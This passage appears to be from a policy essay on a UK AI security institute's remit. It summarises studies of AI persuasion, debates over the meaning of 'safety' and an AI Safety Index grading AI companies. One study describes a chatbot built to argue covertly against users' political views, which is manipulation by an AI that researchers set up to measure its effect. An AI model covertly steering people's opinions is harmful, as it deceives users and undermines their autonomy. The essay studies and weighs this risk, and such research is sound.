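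Domino and Weedon are right that the scope of an assessment is a choice, but this does not show that the institute chose badly. A human rights approach also has to decide which harms to study first. The Hugging Face break-in was a severe security incident of the kind the narrow remit covers, so it is a stronger case for studying organisations alongside models than for moving money to research on bias. Their argument is strongest as a demand that the government explain publicly which harms it has set aside, who will study them and with what budget. Kyle's letter said who would study them and named programmes, but gave no budget figures.

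### Measuring how well AI persuades

Research on persuasion shows how hard it is to keep social questions out of a security remit. The institute studies persuasion because someone could use AI to manipulate people, but measuring persuasion requires experiments on people's political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the institute and three universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people.

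In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. Later experiments added coaching for the debaters and a comparison with professional canvassers.

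| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had cash incentives, chose the policies and could research them beforehand. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

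The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, so a more persuasive model may not leave people better informed.

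The last experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

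### Eight weeks of covert argument

These participants had agreed to a long conversation about a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built the chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

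In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a related subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

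The chatbot seldom had a chance to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had made exposure more likely than normal. They paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

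The group that received covert persuasion was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would be easier to catch.

### From the ability to persuade to an effect on a society

If a message reaches a share *q* of people and moves those it reaches by an average of *d*, the average shift across everyone is

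S = q × d.

Using the covert chatbot increased the share of people who encountered its arguments by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate that those people moved by 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying 0.51 by 0.068 gives about 0.035, which matches the measured effect apart from rounding.

An analyst with only the result of the open conversation might estimate *d* at 0.36. If the analyst then corrected only for exposure, the prediction would be 0.18, more than five times the true figure. The analyst would also need a new value for *d*, because a passing remark persuades less than a conversation about the subject. In conversations where the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

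Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different subjects and countries, and the covert effect would presumably fade too, but it suggests that the lasting difference may be much smaller than tenfold.

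Even an accurate measure of the average shift in opinion does not show the effect on a society. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive models might cancel each other out, while a company that controlled a popular model could favour one side everywhere. A one-percentage-point shift could decide a close election but make no difference in a safe seat. Persuasion might also affect which groups can afford to campaign or whether people trust what they read, neither of which would show up in a measure of opinions on one policy.

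Tests of persuasive ability are still useful for comparing models before release and for showing what might happen where people do sit through a whole conversation, as they might with a fundraiser or a campaign that texts voters. The covert experiment does not rule out stronger methods, because it used one subject and a restrained instruction, and did not train the model to persuade. Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. To follow that advice, the institute would have to study the public's habits as well as the models.

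### The dispute over the word "safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition but in practice reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. The definition matters because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding, whose work other researchers read and whom politicians consult as experts.

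Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe to work together more closely, and want funders to judge each project on its merits. A funder that accepted their definition could still spend most of its money on reducing the risk from biological weapons after comparing the expected benefits, but it could not reject a project on bias simply because bias "isn't safety".

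The UK government has arguably avoided part of this criticism by renaming the institute, since a security institute does not claim to cover every harm. However, the institute still describes itself as the largest government team dedicated to "AI safety and security research".

Fearnley and Habli describe the widening of "safety" as "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, and now also covers milder acts and behaviour between adults at work. They argue that "safety" has similarly spread to new kinds of harm and to less severe ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

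They count existential risk as one of the new kinds of harm, alongside systemic injustice. The institute's narrower remit is therefore not a return to the older engineering definition of safety, which covers health, property and the environment. Its research on AI escaping human control extends "safety" to a new kind of harm, and its research on emotional dependence extends it to less severe harm.

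Fearnley and Habli argue that a broader meaning of "safety" helps assessors notice interactions and trade-offs between harms. It also makes developers state more precisely which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe. The costs include disputes between factions of researchers, especially over whether injustice counts as a safety issue, and critics of concept creep in general warn that a broad term can trivialise the most severe cases. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the costs. For a funder, the greater precision seems the most useful part, because a funder can compare "reduce deaths from AI-assisted attacks" with "reduce wrongful refusals of benefits" but cannot compare two rival meanings of "safety" in the same way.

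The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both kinds of concern but grades them separately. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in six areas, including "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety". Anthropic received a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. The other six companies failed on existential safety.

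Grading current harms and existential safety separately prevents a good record on one from hiding a bad record on the other, although the overall grade averages all six areas. The separate grades do not show which danger is greater. The current harms grade relies heavily on models' safety benchmark scores and the strength of their safeguards, although the 2026 edition added major incidents and military use. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this probably understates the harm, since benchmarks miss effects such as damage to education and the concentration of power. The existential safety grade covers companies' plans, internal controls and research, because no existential catastrophe has occurred that could be measured.
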